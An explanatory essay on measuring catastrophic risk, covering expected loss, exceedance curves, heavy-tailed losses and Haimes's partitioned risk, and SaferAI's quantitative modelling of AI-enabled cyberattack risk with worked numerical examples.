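# Measuring catastrophic risk: what expected loss and other risk metrics capture and miss

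## What risk measures describe and what expected loss means

A risk measure is a number or graph that summarises how much harm an activity could do and how likely that harm is. Engineers use risk measures to design dams and reactors, and banks and insurers use them to decide how much money to hold in reserve for bad years. Researchers now apply them to advanced AI, where the possible harms range from ordinary cybercrime to human extinction. The most common measure is expected loss, which is the average loss over all outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Risk analysts have argued for decades about how far this average can guide decisions on rare disasters, and much of the argument is about what "risk" means.

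### Risk as a list of scenarios

Much later work starts from the definition of risk that Kaplan and Garrick proposed, largely with nuclear reactors in mind, in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981). In their account, a risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. The answers form a list of scenarios, each with its probability and damage, and the whole list is the risk. A hazard, by contrast, is only a source of danger. The ocean is a hazard to everyone who crosses it, but the risk is much larger in a rowboat than in an ocean liner.

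In an invented example, a chemical plant can have at most one of three accidents in a year: a leak that kills one person (a 10% chance), a fire that kills 20 (1%) or an explosion that kills 500 (0.05%). The loss distribution is the full set of possible losses with their probabilities, including the likely case of no accident. The explosion is in its tail, the part that holds the rarest and largest losses. Adding up the probabilities from the worst accident downwards gives a 0.05% chance of at least 500 deaths, a 1.05% chance of at least 20 and an 11.05% chance of at least one. Plotting these sums against the number of deaths gives an exceedance curve, which shows the probability that loss in a given period equals or exceeds each possible size. Kaplan and Garrick called it the risk curve.

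Expected loss comes from the same list. Multiply each loss x by its probability p and add the results:

E[L] = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + pₙxₙ

The plant's expected loss is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.25, or 0.55 deaths a year. The explosion, which happens about once in 2,000 years, contributes nearly half of the total. Expected loss therefore includes the tail, because it counts every scenario on the list in proportion to its probability and its size.

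Kaplan and Garrick thought that the common definition of risk as probability times consequence was misleading, and preferred "probability and consequence". Multiplication gives a rare, terrible accident the same value as a frequent, minor one, and they thought these were plainly not the same thing. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, an engineering textbook page, notes that the single value does not show whether many small scenarios or a few huge ones produce it. The textbook still uses expected value as its primary definition, but recommends using the curve alongside it.

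### Two activities with the same expected loss

Activity A kills 10 people every year. Activity B kills nobody in most years, but once in a million years, on average, it kills 10 million people at once. Both have an expected loss of 10 deaths a year, calculated as 1 × 10 for A and 0.000001 × 10,000,000 for B.

| | Activity A | Activity B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths per year | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of any deaths in a given year | 100% | 0.0001% |
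| Chance of any deaths in a century | 100% | about 0.01% |
| Most likely toll over a century | 1,000 | 0 |
| Toll in the worst year | 10 | 10 million |
| Standard deviation of yearly deaths | 0 | about 10,000 |

A's exceedance curve stays at a probability of 1 up to 10 deaths and then drops to zero. B's stays at one in a million up to 10 million deaths. The area under each curve equals the expected loss, which is 10 deaths in both cases. RiskScape's *Hazard-based probabilistic models*, the guide to a hazard-modelling program from New Zealand, describes computing average annual loss this way.

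The difference between A and B matters to anyone who has to prepare for the harm. Hospitals can plan for A's ten deaths, but no hospital system could cope with B's ten million. A government might also ask whether it would still be functioning the day after B, or whether the society could ever recover (irreversible losses raise problems of their own). Nobody can answer these questions from the expected loss of 10 deaths alone.

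It is much less obvious whether B is *worse* than A. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, define catastrophe aversion as a preference for the less spread-out of two loss distributions with the same average, which here means preferring A. They cite a similar example from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who compared the certain death of 200 people with a one-in-a-million chance that 200 million die. Sunstein argued that losing two-thirds of the US population would harm society far more than a million times as much as losing 200 people. Survey respondents mostly disagree that the catastrophic option is worse. Of the 19 survey results that Rheinberger and Treich tabulate, 13 point towards accepting it, three towards avoiding it, and three are mixed. In one survey, 67% of respondents thought 25 to 30 deaths in separate London Underground accidents were worse than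 the same number in one accident, while 20% thought the single accident was worse.

That evidence is weaker than it looks for a case like B. The choices were hypothetical, and most involved fewer than 1,000 lives. People may also have had reasons unrelated to the size of the disaster. Rheinberger and Treich discuss two versions of a case in which a coin toss decides the fate of two people. In one version both live or both die, and in the other exactly one dies and the coin decides which. The expected loss is one death in both versions. A planner who is averse to catastrophe picks the version with a certain single death, whereas one who dislikes unequal fates would rather the two lived or died together.

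For some decisions, the expected loss that A and B share is the right measure. Suppose each threatens a population of 100 million, and everyone is equally exposed. Each person then has a one-in-ten-million chance of dying in a given year from either activity, so someone deciding what to pay for their own safety has no reason to treat the two differently. Neither does a planner with a fixed budget who counts every death equally, however many others die in the same event. Halving A's toll would save five lives a year, and halving B's probability would save five a year in expectation, so the planner should choose the cheaper programme. This reasoning assumes that deaths are the only harm, which is more plausible for A than for B.

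Critics of expected loss often conflate four problems that can be separated in the example. Reducing B's curve to a single number loses its shape, which is a fault of the metric and the only one of the four that a better graph can fix. If the true frequency is once in 10,000 years, the estimate is wrong, and every other measure built on it will be wrong too. If the analyst counted the deaths but left out the collapse of government that followed them, the scope was too narrow. Someone who thinks, as Sunstein does, that 10 million deaths are more than a million times as bad as 10 disagrees with the valuation.

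### Chance and ignorance

The figures for B assume that its true frequency is known. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, uses a die to distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. If the die is balanced, nobody can predict the next throw, but each face has a known one-in-six chance. This is chance variation, or aleatory uncertainty. If the die may be loaded, the odds themselves are unknown, and this lack of knowledge is epistemic uncertainty. In practice, the classification depends on the modeller. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better analysis.

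Suppose analysts cannot tell whether B strikes once in 100,000 years or once in 10 million, and find the two rates equally credible. The higher rate means an average of 100 deaths a year and the lower rate means one. The expected loss is 50.5 deaths a year, which matches neither estimate and comes almost entirely from the higher one. Kaplan and Garrick represented this kind of uncertainty by drawing a family of curves instead of a single curve, each labelled with a degree of confidence. An analyst who reads a frequency off the 90% curve at 1,000 deaths is 90% confident that accidents killing at least 1,000 people happen no more often than that.

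They also replied to critics who worried about scenarios nobody had thought of. They suggested adding a line called "other" to the list and giving it a probability based on the evidence, including the fact that no such event has happened yet. This at least makes analysts estimate how likely the scenarios they have missed are. It does little more than that for an event as rare as B, because we would expect a century without a disaster at either of the two rates.

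Much of this carries over directly to AI. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) use Kaplan and Garrick's definition of risk and regard the uncertainty about AI as largely epistemic, partly because there is so little historical data. They recommend using a risk model, a structured account of how a hazard leads to harm, with a number on each step. The quantity of interest is often uplift, the increase in a risk when people have access to a given AI system compared with when they don't. Touzet and colleagues stress that a capability score, such as a result on a hacking test, is an input to a risk model and should not be treated as its output, which has to be in units of likelihood and harm.

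### Why organisations use expected loss

Expected losses add up across hazards. If one hazard costs 10 lives a year on average and another also costs 10, together they cost 20, whether or not they tend to strike at the same time. Verisk's *Modeling Fundamentals Combining Loss Metrics*, written for users of the company's catastrophe software, warns that other points on the curve do not add up this way. If two independent hazards each have a 1% chance per year of killing 1,000 people, each has a "one-in-100-year loss" of 1,000 deaths. The one-in-100-year loss for the pair is still 1,000 rather than 2,000, because both strike in the same year only once in 10,000 years on average.

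Expected loss also converts easily into money. Standard cost-benefit analysis multiplies expected deaths by a "value of statistical life", for which the US Environmental Protection Agency used about $8 million when Rheinberger and Treich wrote. Removing either A or B would therefore be worth $80 million a year, with no premium for the more catastrophic one. This is a defensible way to decide how much to spend on prevention, but it would not work for setting reserves. A fund that collected $80 million a year against B would hold $8 billion after a century, before interest, against a loss valued at $80 trillion by the same method.

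Expected loss is also used for ranking. FEMA, the US disaster agency, compares communities by the yearly dollar loss they can expect from natural hazards. FEMA's *Expected Annual Loss* calculates this by multiplying exposure, annual frequency and the historic loss ratio. FEMA's *Annualized Frequency* points out that under the standard equation, a small area with no recorded occurrence of a hazard would get a frequency of zero, and so an expected loss of zero. This is an estimation fault of the kind described above, and readers could not detect it from the final score.

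Banks use expected loss to plan for average losses and other measures to prepare for extreme ones. In *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005), the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, calculates the expected loss on a loan as the probability of default, times the amount outstanding, times the share the bank will not recover. A $1 million loan with a 2% chance of default and a 40% loss rate has an expected loss of $8,000. Banks treat expected losses as a cost of doing business and cover them through pricing and provisions. They hold capital for the rare years when losses run far above the average. They decide how much to hold using value at risk, the level that losses will not exceed with a stated probability, such as 99%. A related measure, expected shortfall, is the average loss in a stated percentage of the worst cases,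 such as the worst 1%.

The average works for ordinary lending because a bank has thousands of small loans, and bad luck on some tends to be offset by good luck on others. Economists have made a similar case for governments. *A Note on the Arrow-Lind Theorem*, by Foldes and Rees, reports that Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind proved that under certain conditions the social cost of a public project's risk shrinks towards zero as the population grows, so that expected net benefit alone is enough to judge the project. B seems unable to meet any such conditions, because a death cannot be divided among taxpayers and B's deaths arrive together. The economist Richard Zeckhauser thought the distinctive feature of catastrophes was that they come as "a big bundle". Averages are also unreliable where a loss distribution has a heavy tail, in which a few extreme events make up much of the total.

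### Catastrophic risk, existential catastrophe and safety

Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large harm, and authors disagree widely about how large. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, gives the examples of several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) uses a far lower threshold, the $1.4 billion in economic damage that US agencies once used to define a national-level event. At $8 million per death, that is equivalent to 175 deaths. B is catastrophic by either standard.

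B is not an existential catastrophe, though. That term means human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential, and 10 million deaths would be roughly one person in 800. Chin treats existential risk as a subset of catastrophic risk, which is reasonable as long as the difference is not taken to be only the number of deaths. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates biological survival, civilisational capacity and meaningful human agency, and argues that mortality alone cannot measure existential severity. If people permanently lost control of their future but nobody died, that outcome would add nothing to an expected death toll.

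The expected-loss formula needs a value of x for every scenario, but there is no agreed value for existential catastrophe. *The Loss of Control Playbook* reports finding no numerical definition of the term in the literature. Rheinberger and Treich describe one attempt to price extinction, by the judge Richard Posner, who multiplied a future population of 12 billion by $28 million per person and got $336 quadrillion. Others have called that much too small.

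Managed risk and existential safety differ in a similar way. A risk is managed when safeguards keep it below a chosen level while the activity continues. If better safeguards cut B's frequency from once in a million years to once in 10 million, its expected loss falls to one death a year, and a regulator might reasonably accept that. Existential safety is justified confidence that an activity will not lead to an existential catastrophe. It cannot require zero risk because, in Kaplan and Garrick's view, safeguards can make a risk as small as one likes but never remove it. Whether the confidence is justified depends on how complete the list of scenarios is and how good the evidence is for each number. Developers may present that evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

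Touzet and colleagues surveyed five industries, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, and found that each combines probability estimates for a broad range of risks with deterministic guarantees against events it considers unacceptable. They doubt that AI developers can offer equally strong guarantees today, because training produces the internal logic of AI systems and no engineer has a blueprint of it.

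## How a quantified risk profile is built

Touzet and colleagues made the general case for AI risk models. In December 2025 their AI risk management organisation, SaferAI, also published two companion papers on quantifying them. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out six steps: choose scenarios, break them into parts, set a baseline without AI, pick indicators of an AI system's capabilities, ask experts how much those capabilities would help an attacker, and combine the answers by simulation. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack.

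Both papers begin by criticizing how AI developers usually work: they test a model for a dangerous capability and add safeguards if the capability exceeds a set level. Nobody estimates harm in this process, so nobody can say how much harm the safeguards prevent or whether they are enough.

### From scenarios to a formula

No team can analyse every possible attack, so the first step is to pick representative ones. The SaferAI researchers describe each attack by its attacker, victim and method. They grade attackers on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND, which runs from amateur hackers to the most capable state operations. These categories allow 560 combinations. The researchers dropped the implausible ones, such as amateurs breaking into well-guarded defence targets. Of the rest, they kept nine where they expected AI to make a difference, favouring attacks that have been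 common in the past.

Murray and colleagues admit that this favours familiar attacks, but defend it by noting that they are looking only 12 months ahead. That defence seems reasonable for ordinary cybercrime, but it is much less reassuring for catastrophes, which may well be of a kind that has never happened.

The second step breaks each scenario into factors that someone could estimate:

Expected annual loss = actors × attempts per actor per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

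The formula has separate terms for actors and attempts because AI could raise the number of attacks in two ways. It could bring in people who would not otherwise have tried, or it could let existing attackers work faster.

The probability of success is the hardest of the four to judge, so the researchers break it down further by the steps of the attack. They take the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts hackers' methods into 14 tactics, such as getting into a network or moving around inside it. They include a tactic only if failing at it would stop the whole attack.

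If an attacker must complete every step, the probabilities multiply. This is the AND rule:

P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Each p here is the chance of completing a step *given that the earlier steps worked*, so the rule does not require the steps to be unrelated. If an attacker has several routes to the same goal and can try them all, one success is enough. The OR rule works out the chance that every route fails and subtracts it from one:

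P(success) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₖ)

The OR rule assumes that the routes succeed or fail independently. A third rule, CHOICE, covers attackers who can try only one route, for instance because a failed attempt would expose them.

How far to take the splitting is not obvious. Experts find narrow questions easier to answer, and narrow steps are easier to match with tests of AI systems. But Murray and colleagues point out that an expert who judges an attack as a whole can draw on knowledge of routes that no diagram includes. Experts who estimate small pieces may also each have a different attack in mind, so their combined estimates may not describe any attack that could happen.

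### A worked case

Suppose 200 criminal groups each attempt five ransomware attacks a year. An attack has four steps, shown here with their probabilities of success: getting an employee to open a malicious email (0.8), running the malicious software (0.5), gaining administrator rights (0.3) and locking the victim's files (0.5). A successful attack causes $250,000 in damage on average. All of these numbers are invented.

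The probabilities of the four steps multiply to 0.06, so on average 60 of the groups' 1,000 combined attempts succeed. The expected loss is $15 million a year.

The 0.3 probability of gaining administrator rights could come from the OR rule. If a stolen password works with probability 0.2 and an unpatched software flaw with probability 0.125, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8 × 0.875, or 0.3. An attacker who could try only one would have at best a 0.2 chance of gaining those rights, and the expected loss would fall to $10 million.

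Now suppose AI lets each group attempt twice as many attacks and doubles its chance of gaining administrator rights.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | 200 | 200 |
| Attempts per actor per year | 5 | 10 |
| Step probabilities | 0.8, 0.5, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.8, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5 |
| Probability of success | 6% | 12% |
| Successful attacks per year | 60 | 240 |
| Damage per success | $250,000 | $250,000 |
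| Expected annual loss | $15 million | $60 million |

The uplift is $45 million a year, or a factor of four, because two changes that each look modest multiply. The $60 million total could also come from attacks that were no more frequent but cost $1 million each, and a defender would want to respond to those quite differently. This is a good reason to publish the factors along with the result.

### Baselines, indicators and expert estimates

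In the third step, the researchers estimate every factor for attackers who get no useful help from AI. They use past attack rates, incident reports and case studies, mostly from the two or three years before criminals widely used AI. A specialist reviews each scenario.

The team ran a small test of that review. In one scenario with twelve probabilities, they replaced three with false values, each with a made-up rationale, and gave the scenario to one of their cybersecurity reviewers. The reviewer objected to all three. The team had raised its estimate for the step of running malicious code from 50% to 85%, and the reviewer suggested 60%. This suggests that a specialist who is looking for large errors can find them, but the team tested only one reviewer and had warned that the scenario might contain false values.

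The fourth step is to pick indicators, which are measurements of an AI system that are relevant to the factors. The researchers chose benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. They would have preferred experiments in which people attempt a task with and without AI, but these are expensive and go out of date with each new AI model. They reviewed about two dozen cybersecurity benchmarks and kept two. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles from competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. Neither tests how well an AI system can deceive people, even though phishing is one of the nine scenarios.

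The fifth step connects the test scores to the factors. Nobody has data on this, so the researchers ask experts. They show an expert one benchmark task and ask how likely a given kind of attacker would be to complete a given step of the attack with an AI model's help, if that task were the hardest the model could reliably solve. They repeat the question for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, which gives a rough curve from benchmark score to probability. The experts estimate the number of actors, the number of attempts and the damage in the same way.

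For each estimate, experts give the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies within the range. They then discuss their answers as a group and revise them privately, with no pressure to agree. One scenario with ten factors and five difficulty levels needs 50 estimates from each expert, and Murray and colleagues report that such a scenario can take up to a month of part-time work.

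That is too slow for nine scenarios, so the team also simulated experts. They prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5, an AI model from Anthropic, to answer as five cybersecurity professionals, each with their own background and way of thinking.

### Combining the estimates

The last step is Monte Carlo simulation, or repeated random sampling. The computer draws a value for each factor from an expert's range, calculates the expected loss from the formula, and starts again. After many draws, the spread of the results shows how uncertain the estimate is. In the worked case without AI, the expected loss is $50 million times the probability of gaining administrator rights. If experts thought that probability could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.6, the results would range from $5 million to $30 million.

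To draw values at random, the researchers have to turn each expert's few numbers into a full distribution. They use beta distributions for probabilities, because these stay between 0 and 1. For quantities such as damage they use a related shape called PERT, with a lower limit a, a most likely value m and an upper limit b. Its mean is

μ = (a + 4m + b) / 6

The upper limit can greatly change the expected loss even when the best guess stays the same. Suppose the most likely damage is still $250,000, but the fitted limits are $50,000 and $2 million. The mean is then about $508,000, and the expected loss in the worked case doubles to $30.5 million. Multiplying everyone's best guesses together would miss this increase, which is why the researchers sample from whole distributions.

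In each draw, all the values come from one randomly chosen expert. This keeps a pessimist's answers together instead of mixing them with answers from more optimistic experts.

### Results for nine kinds of cyberattack

In the cyber study, Murray and colleagues invited 43 specialists, and nine accepted. These nine worked on one scenario, in which mid-level criminals attack small businesses with ransomware. The simulated experts produced the estimates for the other eight scenarios, and one human specialist checked them for implausible values.

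The team compared the baseline with two levels of AI capability. The first was the state of the art in October 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete 55% of Cybench and the best result on BountyBench was 12.5%. The second was a hypothetical AI model that could solve every task on both benchmarks.

At the October 2025 level, expected losses rose above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest increase was for phishing by amateurs, where the simulated experts thought AI was already good at writing personal emails and gathering information on targets. In some scenarios AI mostly increased the number of attacks, and in others it made them more likely to work or more damaging. With both benchmarks fully solved, the estimates were substantially higher still.

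The two exceptions were espionage by top-level state hackers and ransomware against large companies, where expected losses fell. The simulated experts reasoned partly that clumsy AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. The researchers also found that the baseline ranges for some factors had a long tail on one side, and the simulated experts often replaced them with narrower, more even ranges. This lowers the mean even if the best guess stays the same, so it explains some of the apparent fall in risk. It may well have also reduced the estimates in the seven scenarios where risk rose.

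Human experts and simulated experts both estimated one scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were often lower, by up to 70%. The humans' estimates of the total increase in risk were much higher than the simulated experts', in some cases by more than a factor of ten.

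The human distribution was also far more lopsided. Its mean lay above its middle half, so at least three-quarters of the draws were below the mean, and a minority of very high draws pulled it up. For example, four equally likely values of $5 million, $10 million, $15 million and $170 million have a mean of $50 million, more than three times any of the lower three. Because each draw comes from one expert, a single very worried expert out of nine could produce much of this effect.

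The October 2025 setting is now more than a year old and no longer describes the best AI systems. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a workshop of 22 experts, still refers to the 2025 findings. The SaferAI team advised against using the exact figures for decisions and thought them more useful for comparisons, such as which defences to strengthen first. Even comparisons between scenarios need some care because of how the simulated experts affected the tails.

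### Where the tail drops out

Each draw in the simulation is an *expected* annual loss, and the draws differ only because the experts are unsure of the inputs. Their spread is not the loss distribution of the previous section, because it leaves out the chance variation in losses from year to year.

Activity B kills 10 million people once in a million years on average. An analyst who knew that frequency and death toll exactly would have no uncertainty to sample from. Every draw would be 10 deaths a year, so the graph would be a single spike at 10, and the 10 million deaths would not appear on it.

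The method paper's abstract gives the probability that annual damage exceeds some amount as an example of what the method can produce. The team's simulation supports a narrower claim about how confident the experts are that *average* annual damage exceeds that amount. To estimate the probability for a single year, the researchers would need a second layer of sampling that simulates individual years. Murray and colleagues list this as a possible extension and left it out to keep the first version simple.

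Their choice of distributions adds to the problem. A PERT distribution has a hard upper limit, which rules out impossible values but also anything worse than the experts had in mind. Suppose that one successful attack in a thousand spreads out of control and costs $1 billion. That adds $1 million to the average damage per success, so in the worked case, with 60 successes a year, the expected loss would rise from $15 million to about $75 million. An expert asked for the mean damage should include that rare attack, but few people can do this by intuition. In the terms used earlier, this is a fault of estimation, because expected loss would count the attack if the estimates included it.

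The researchers acknowledge much of this. They expect damage per attack to have a heavy tail, believe their method probably underestimates total risk when it does, and advise analysts to model tail risks separately. In the cyber study, they add that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm will exceed a given level.

They also treat most of the factors as unrelated. One would expect more criminals to join in as attacks become more likely to succeed, for example, but the simulation does not link the two. (Dependence of this kind, and scenarios missing from the list, come up again under errors in risk models.)

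Other simplifications would make the estimates too high. The team assumed that defenders do not improve in response to AI, and that attackers can use an AI model's full abilities without safeguards. So it would be wrong to treat every figure as an underestimate, although the simplifications that bear on catastrophes mostly lower the estimates.

### Estimating in bands

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) recommend coarse bands rather than precise estimates for both likelihood and severity, with each band covering roughly a factor of ten. They recommend this because new or very rare events have little or no history from which to calculate a precise probability, so a figure such as 0.3% would suggest knowledge that nobody has.

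They also doubt that the engineering approach transfers directly to AI. An engineer can estimate the risk of a power cut by combining the failure rates of generators, lines and breakers. A modern AI model cannot be divided into components like these, and its behaviour can change with further training. Their assessors therefore start from features of the AI system, such as its capabilities, specialist knowledge and the tools it can use, and trace how each could lead to harm. They also work backwards from potential harms to the features that would make them possible. The assessors record their evidence and assumptions, and a software tool collects the results in a report card.

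As Murray and colleagues summarise it, the framework uses a ten-level risk matrix, with severities that run from marginal to globally catastrophic, and a short formula for likelihood:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

With invented values of 0.5, 0.02 and 0.1, this comes to one in a thousand. An assessor would report the band around that figure.

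Bands show how uncertain an estimate is, but they make it harder to see change. If one band covered losses from $10 million to $100 million, the worked case would fall into it both with and without AI, and a fourfold increase in risk would not show up. Multiplying bands also produces a wider range. If an event has a probability between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 a year, and would kill between one million and 10 million people, the expected loss could be anything from 100 to 10,000 deaths a year. That range may fairly reflect what anyone knows about such an event, but it would not help much in choosing between two safeguards that differ by 20%.

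The approach does have a clear advantage for the worst cases. Assessors using a severity scale that goes up to global catastrophe have to assess the top of the scale, whereas the SaferAI team could fill in every input to its cyber formula without considering a disaster.

### Estimating the chance of crossing a threshold

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes estimating the probability that risk has passed a stated threshold, instead of estimating a total. It uses a Bayesian network, which is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with a table of probabilities for how each variable depends on the ones that point to it. The SaferAI team also uses Bayesian networks, to combine the steps of a particular attack. The network in *Toward Risk Thresholds* represents the wider situation, including how well defenders are doing, and its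 final variable is the state of the threshold, with values such as "low", "high" or "intolerable".

A toy network with two variables shows how this works. Suppose there is a 40% chance that AI can run convincing phishing campaigns without human help. If it can, the chance that phishing has crossed the threshold is 30%, and if not, it is 5%. The overall probability that the threshold has been crossed is 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.05, or 15%. If a test then shows that AI has the ability, this estimate rises to 30%. The network can also be used to infer in the other direction. If the threshold turned out to have been crossed, the probability that AI had the ability would rise from 40% to 80% (0.12 divided by 0.15).

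This ability to update is the main attraction, because evidence about AI arrives in pieces and in many forms. Jackson and colleagues' case study of phishing draws on an experiment in which fully automated AI phishing got 54% of its targets to click, about as many as human experts managed and far above the 12% for ordinary phishing emails. They also cite counts of phishing attacks, which rose from about 275,000 in the second quarter of 2020 to 1.13 million in the same quarter of 2025. The experiment is direct evidence of what AI can do, but the attack counts are much harder to use because attacks might have increased for many reasons and the counts don't separate out AI's share.

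The probability of crossing a threshold doesn't measure how far past it the outcome might go. It could be 15% whether the likely result was a bad year for fraud or the collapse of online banking. The sample threshold in the Berkeley paper is a condition rather than an amount of loss, roughly that AI has changed attackers' methods faster than defenders can keep up, so an analyst would need further steps to estimate losses in money or lives from it. Someone also has to decide what counts as intolerable, which Jackson and colleagues regard as a question for society and not for statistics.

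Another practical difficulty is that the tables grow quickly. A variable that depends on five others, each with four possible states, needs 1,024 rows, and experts would have to fill in most of them. Jackson and colleagues add in their workshop paper that a standard Bayesian network cannot contain loops, so it cannot directly show attackers and defenders reacting to each other.

The same paper raises a problem for scenario methods in particular, which is that analysts can model only some of the ways harm could happen. Participants at the workshop suggested that many current estimates are in effect lower bounds. A lower bound can still be useful. If several imperfect risk models all rank one safeguard as more effective than another, that is a reason to choose it, even if their estimates of the risk differ widely. But a regulator who wants to know that a risk is below some limit needs an upper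 bound, and adding up a selection of scenarios cannot provide one.

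## Why an average can hide a rare catastrophe

Expected loss counts every disaster in principle, but analysts have to estimate it from past events or experts' ranges. Either source can leave out the rare disasters that contribute most to expected loss, as the upper limits on damage did in the cyber study. The error can be large when losses have a heavy tail.

### A record of 100 losses

The standard example of a heavy tail is the Pareto distribution. If the smallest possible loss is m and the exponent is a, the probability that a loss exceeds x is

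P(loss > x) = (m / x)^a

A lower exponent means a heavier tail. Suppose a type of accident costs at least $1 million (m) and the exponent (a) is 1.1. The median loss, m × 2^(1/a), is about $1.9 million. The mean, m × a / (a − 1), is $11 million, and about 93% of accidents cost less than that.

The worst fraction p of accidents contributes p^(1 − 1/a) of the mean. The worst 1%, which cost at least $66 million each, therefore account for about 66% of the mean. The worst 0.01%, which cost at least $4.3 billion each, account for about 43%.

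Suppose an analyst averages the losses in a record of 100 accidents. There is a 37% chance (0.99 to the power of 100) that the record contains none of the worst 1% of accidents. Records like that have an average loss of about $3.8 million, roughly a third of the true mean, and the analyst would see nothing wrong with them. About one record in 100 contains a loss of at least $4.3 billion, which by itself pushes the average above $43 million. These errors cancel out over many records, but the analyst has only one.

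Fitting a Pareto curve to the record still leaves the mean loss very uncertain. With 100 accidents, the standard error on the exponent is about 0.11, so the analyst could not rule out an exponent of 1.2 or 1.0. The median loss is $1.8 million at 1.2 and $2 million at 1.0, but the mean goes from $6 million to infinite.

Heavy tails are common in practice. *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) lists pandemics, earthquakes and wars among the examples. It also reports that between 1871 and 2021 the largest monthly fall in the S&P 500 was 26.4% and the largest rise was 50.3%, whereas a bell curve with the same mean and spread would have produced extremes of about 15% and 16%. *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter* (Quiggin, 2018) attributes around half or more of the expected welfare loss from climate change to outcomes that climate scientists call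 "extremely unlikely", meaning a probability of up to 5%. Most risks that people insure against, such as car crashes, also meet that definition.

### When the mean is infinite

We can see why a mean can be infinite by splitting the losses into bands, each with an upper limit ten times that of the one before. The table shows how much each band adds to the mean, in millions of dollars, when the minimum loss is $1 million.

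| Size of loss | Exponent 1.1 | Exponent 1.0 | Exponent 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million to $10 million | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| $10 million to $100 million | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| $100 million to $1 billion | 1.4 | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | 1.1 | 2.3 | 4.6 |

At an exponent of 1, a loss ten times as large is ten times as rare, so every band adds the same amount and the total grows without limit. Each band adds more than the last if the exponent is below 1, and less if it is above 1. Above 1 the total is finite, although at 1.1 the contributions shrink slowly.

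No accident can destroy more than there is, so losses have a ceiling and their mean is always finite, but the analyst has to know the ceiling to calculate it. At an exponent of 1, counting every loss above $1 billion as $1 billion gives a mean of $7.9 million. Raising the ceiling to $1 trillion nearly doubles the mean, to $14.8 million, even though only one accident in 1,000 costs more than $1 billion.

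### Haimes and the "fallacy of the expected value"

Better data would solve the problem of the short record, but even perfect data would not remove an objection raised by the systems engineer Yacov Haimes. Like Kaplan and Garrick, he complained in *Risk of Extreme Events and the Fallacy of the Expected Value* (1992) that averaging puts catastrophes on the same footing as minor events. He added that managers worry about the particular case in front of them, not the average outcome of all similar cases.

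Haimes's remedy was to report several averages. Mitsiopoulos and Haimes (1989), in *Generalized Quantification of Risk Associated with Extreme Events*, describe a method that typically divides losses into three ranges, from frequent and small to rare and large, and calculates the expected loss within each. Applied to the Pareto example with an exponent of 1.1, it might look like this:

| Range | Average loss within the range | Contribution to the overall mean |
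|---|---|---|
| Smallest 90% of losses | $2.3 million | $2.1 million |
| Next 9% | $19 million | $1.7 million |
| Worst 1% | $724 million | $7.2 million |

Suppose one safety measure halves the loss in the smallest 90% of accidents, and another prevents one in seven of the worst 1%. Each saves about $1 million per accident on average, so expected loss is about the same with either one. But a company that could not survive a $66 million loss has a very good reason to choose the second. *Risk Assessment of Extreme Events* applies the method to a similar choice, in which the owner of an old dam must weigh the cost of structural changes against the added safety.

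"Fallacy" seems too strong a word. The three contributions add up to the same $11 million, and the overall mean suits a government with thousands of dams for the same reason it suits a bank with thousands of loans. Haimes is right that the mean is a poor guide for the owner of a single dam, but his method does not help with estimation. The $724 million figure (an expected shortfall, in insurers' terms) matters most, and a record of 100 accidents would contain about one event from which to estimate it.

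### Averaging severity scores

Averaging severity scores can hide even more. Suppose each level on a scale represents ten times as many deaths as the level below it, from one death at level 1 to a billion at level 10.

An activity with a 99% chance of level 1 and a 1% chance of level 10 has a mean severity of 1.09, which looks harmless, but its expected death toll is about 10 million, which would be level 8. An activity that always kills ten people has a mean severity of 2, so it would rank as more dangerous.

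Here the average hides the catastrophe even though the assessor listed it and got every probability right. Expected loss would count a billion deaths as a billion times as bad as one, but the mean score counts them as ten times as bad. The assessor can avoid this by converting scores back into deaths or dollars before averaging, or by reporting the probability of each level instead of an average.

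### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Economists often weight losses by how much they matter to the people who bear them, since losing $1,000 hurts a poor person more than a rich one. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman showed that this weighting, combined with ignorance about the tail, can make catastrophes dominate the calculation completely. He called this result the "dismal theorem".

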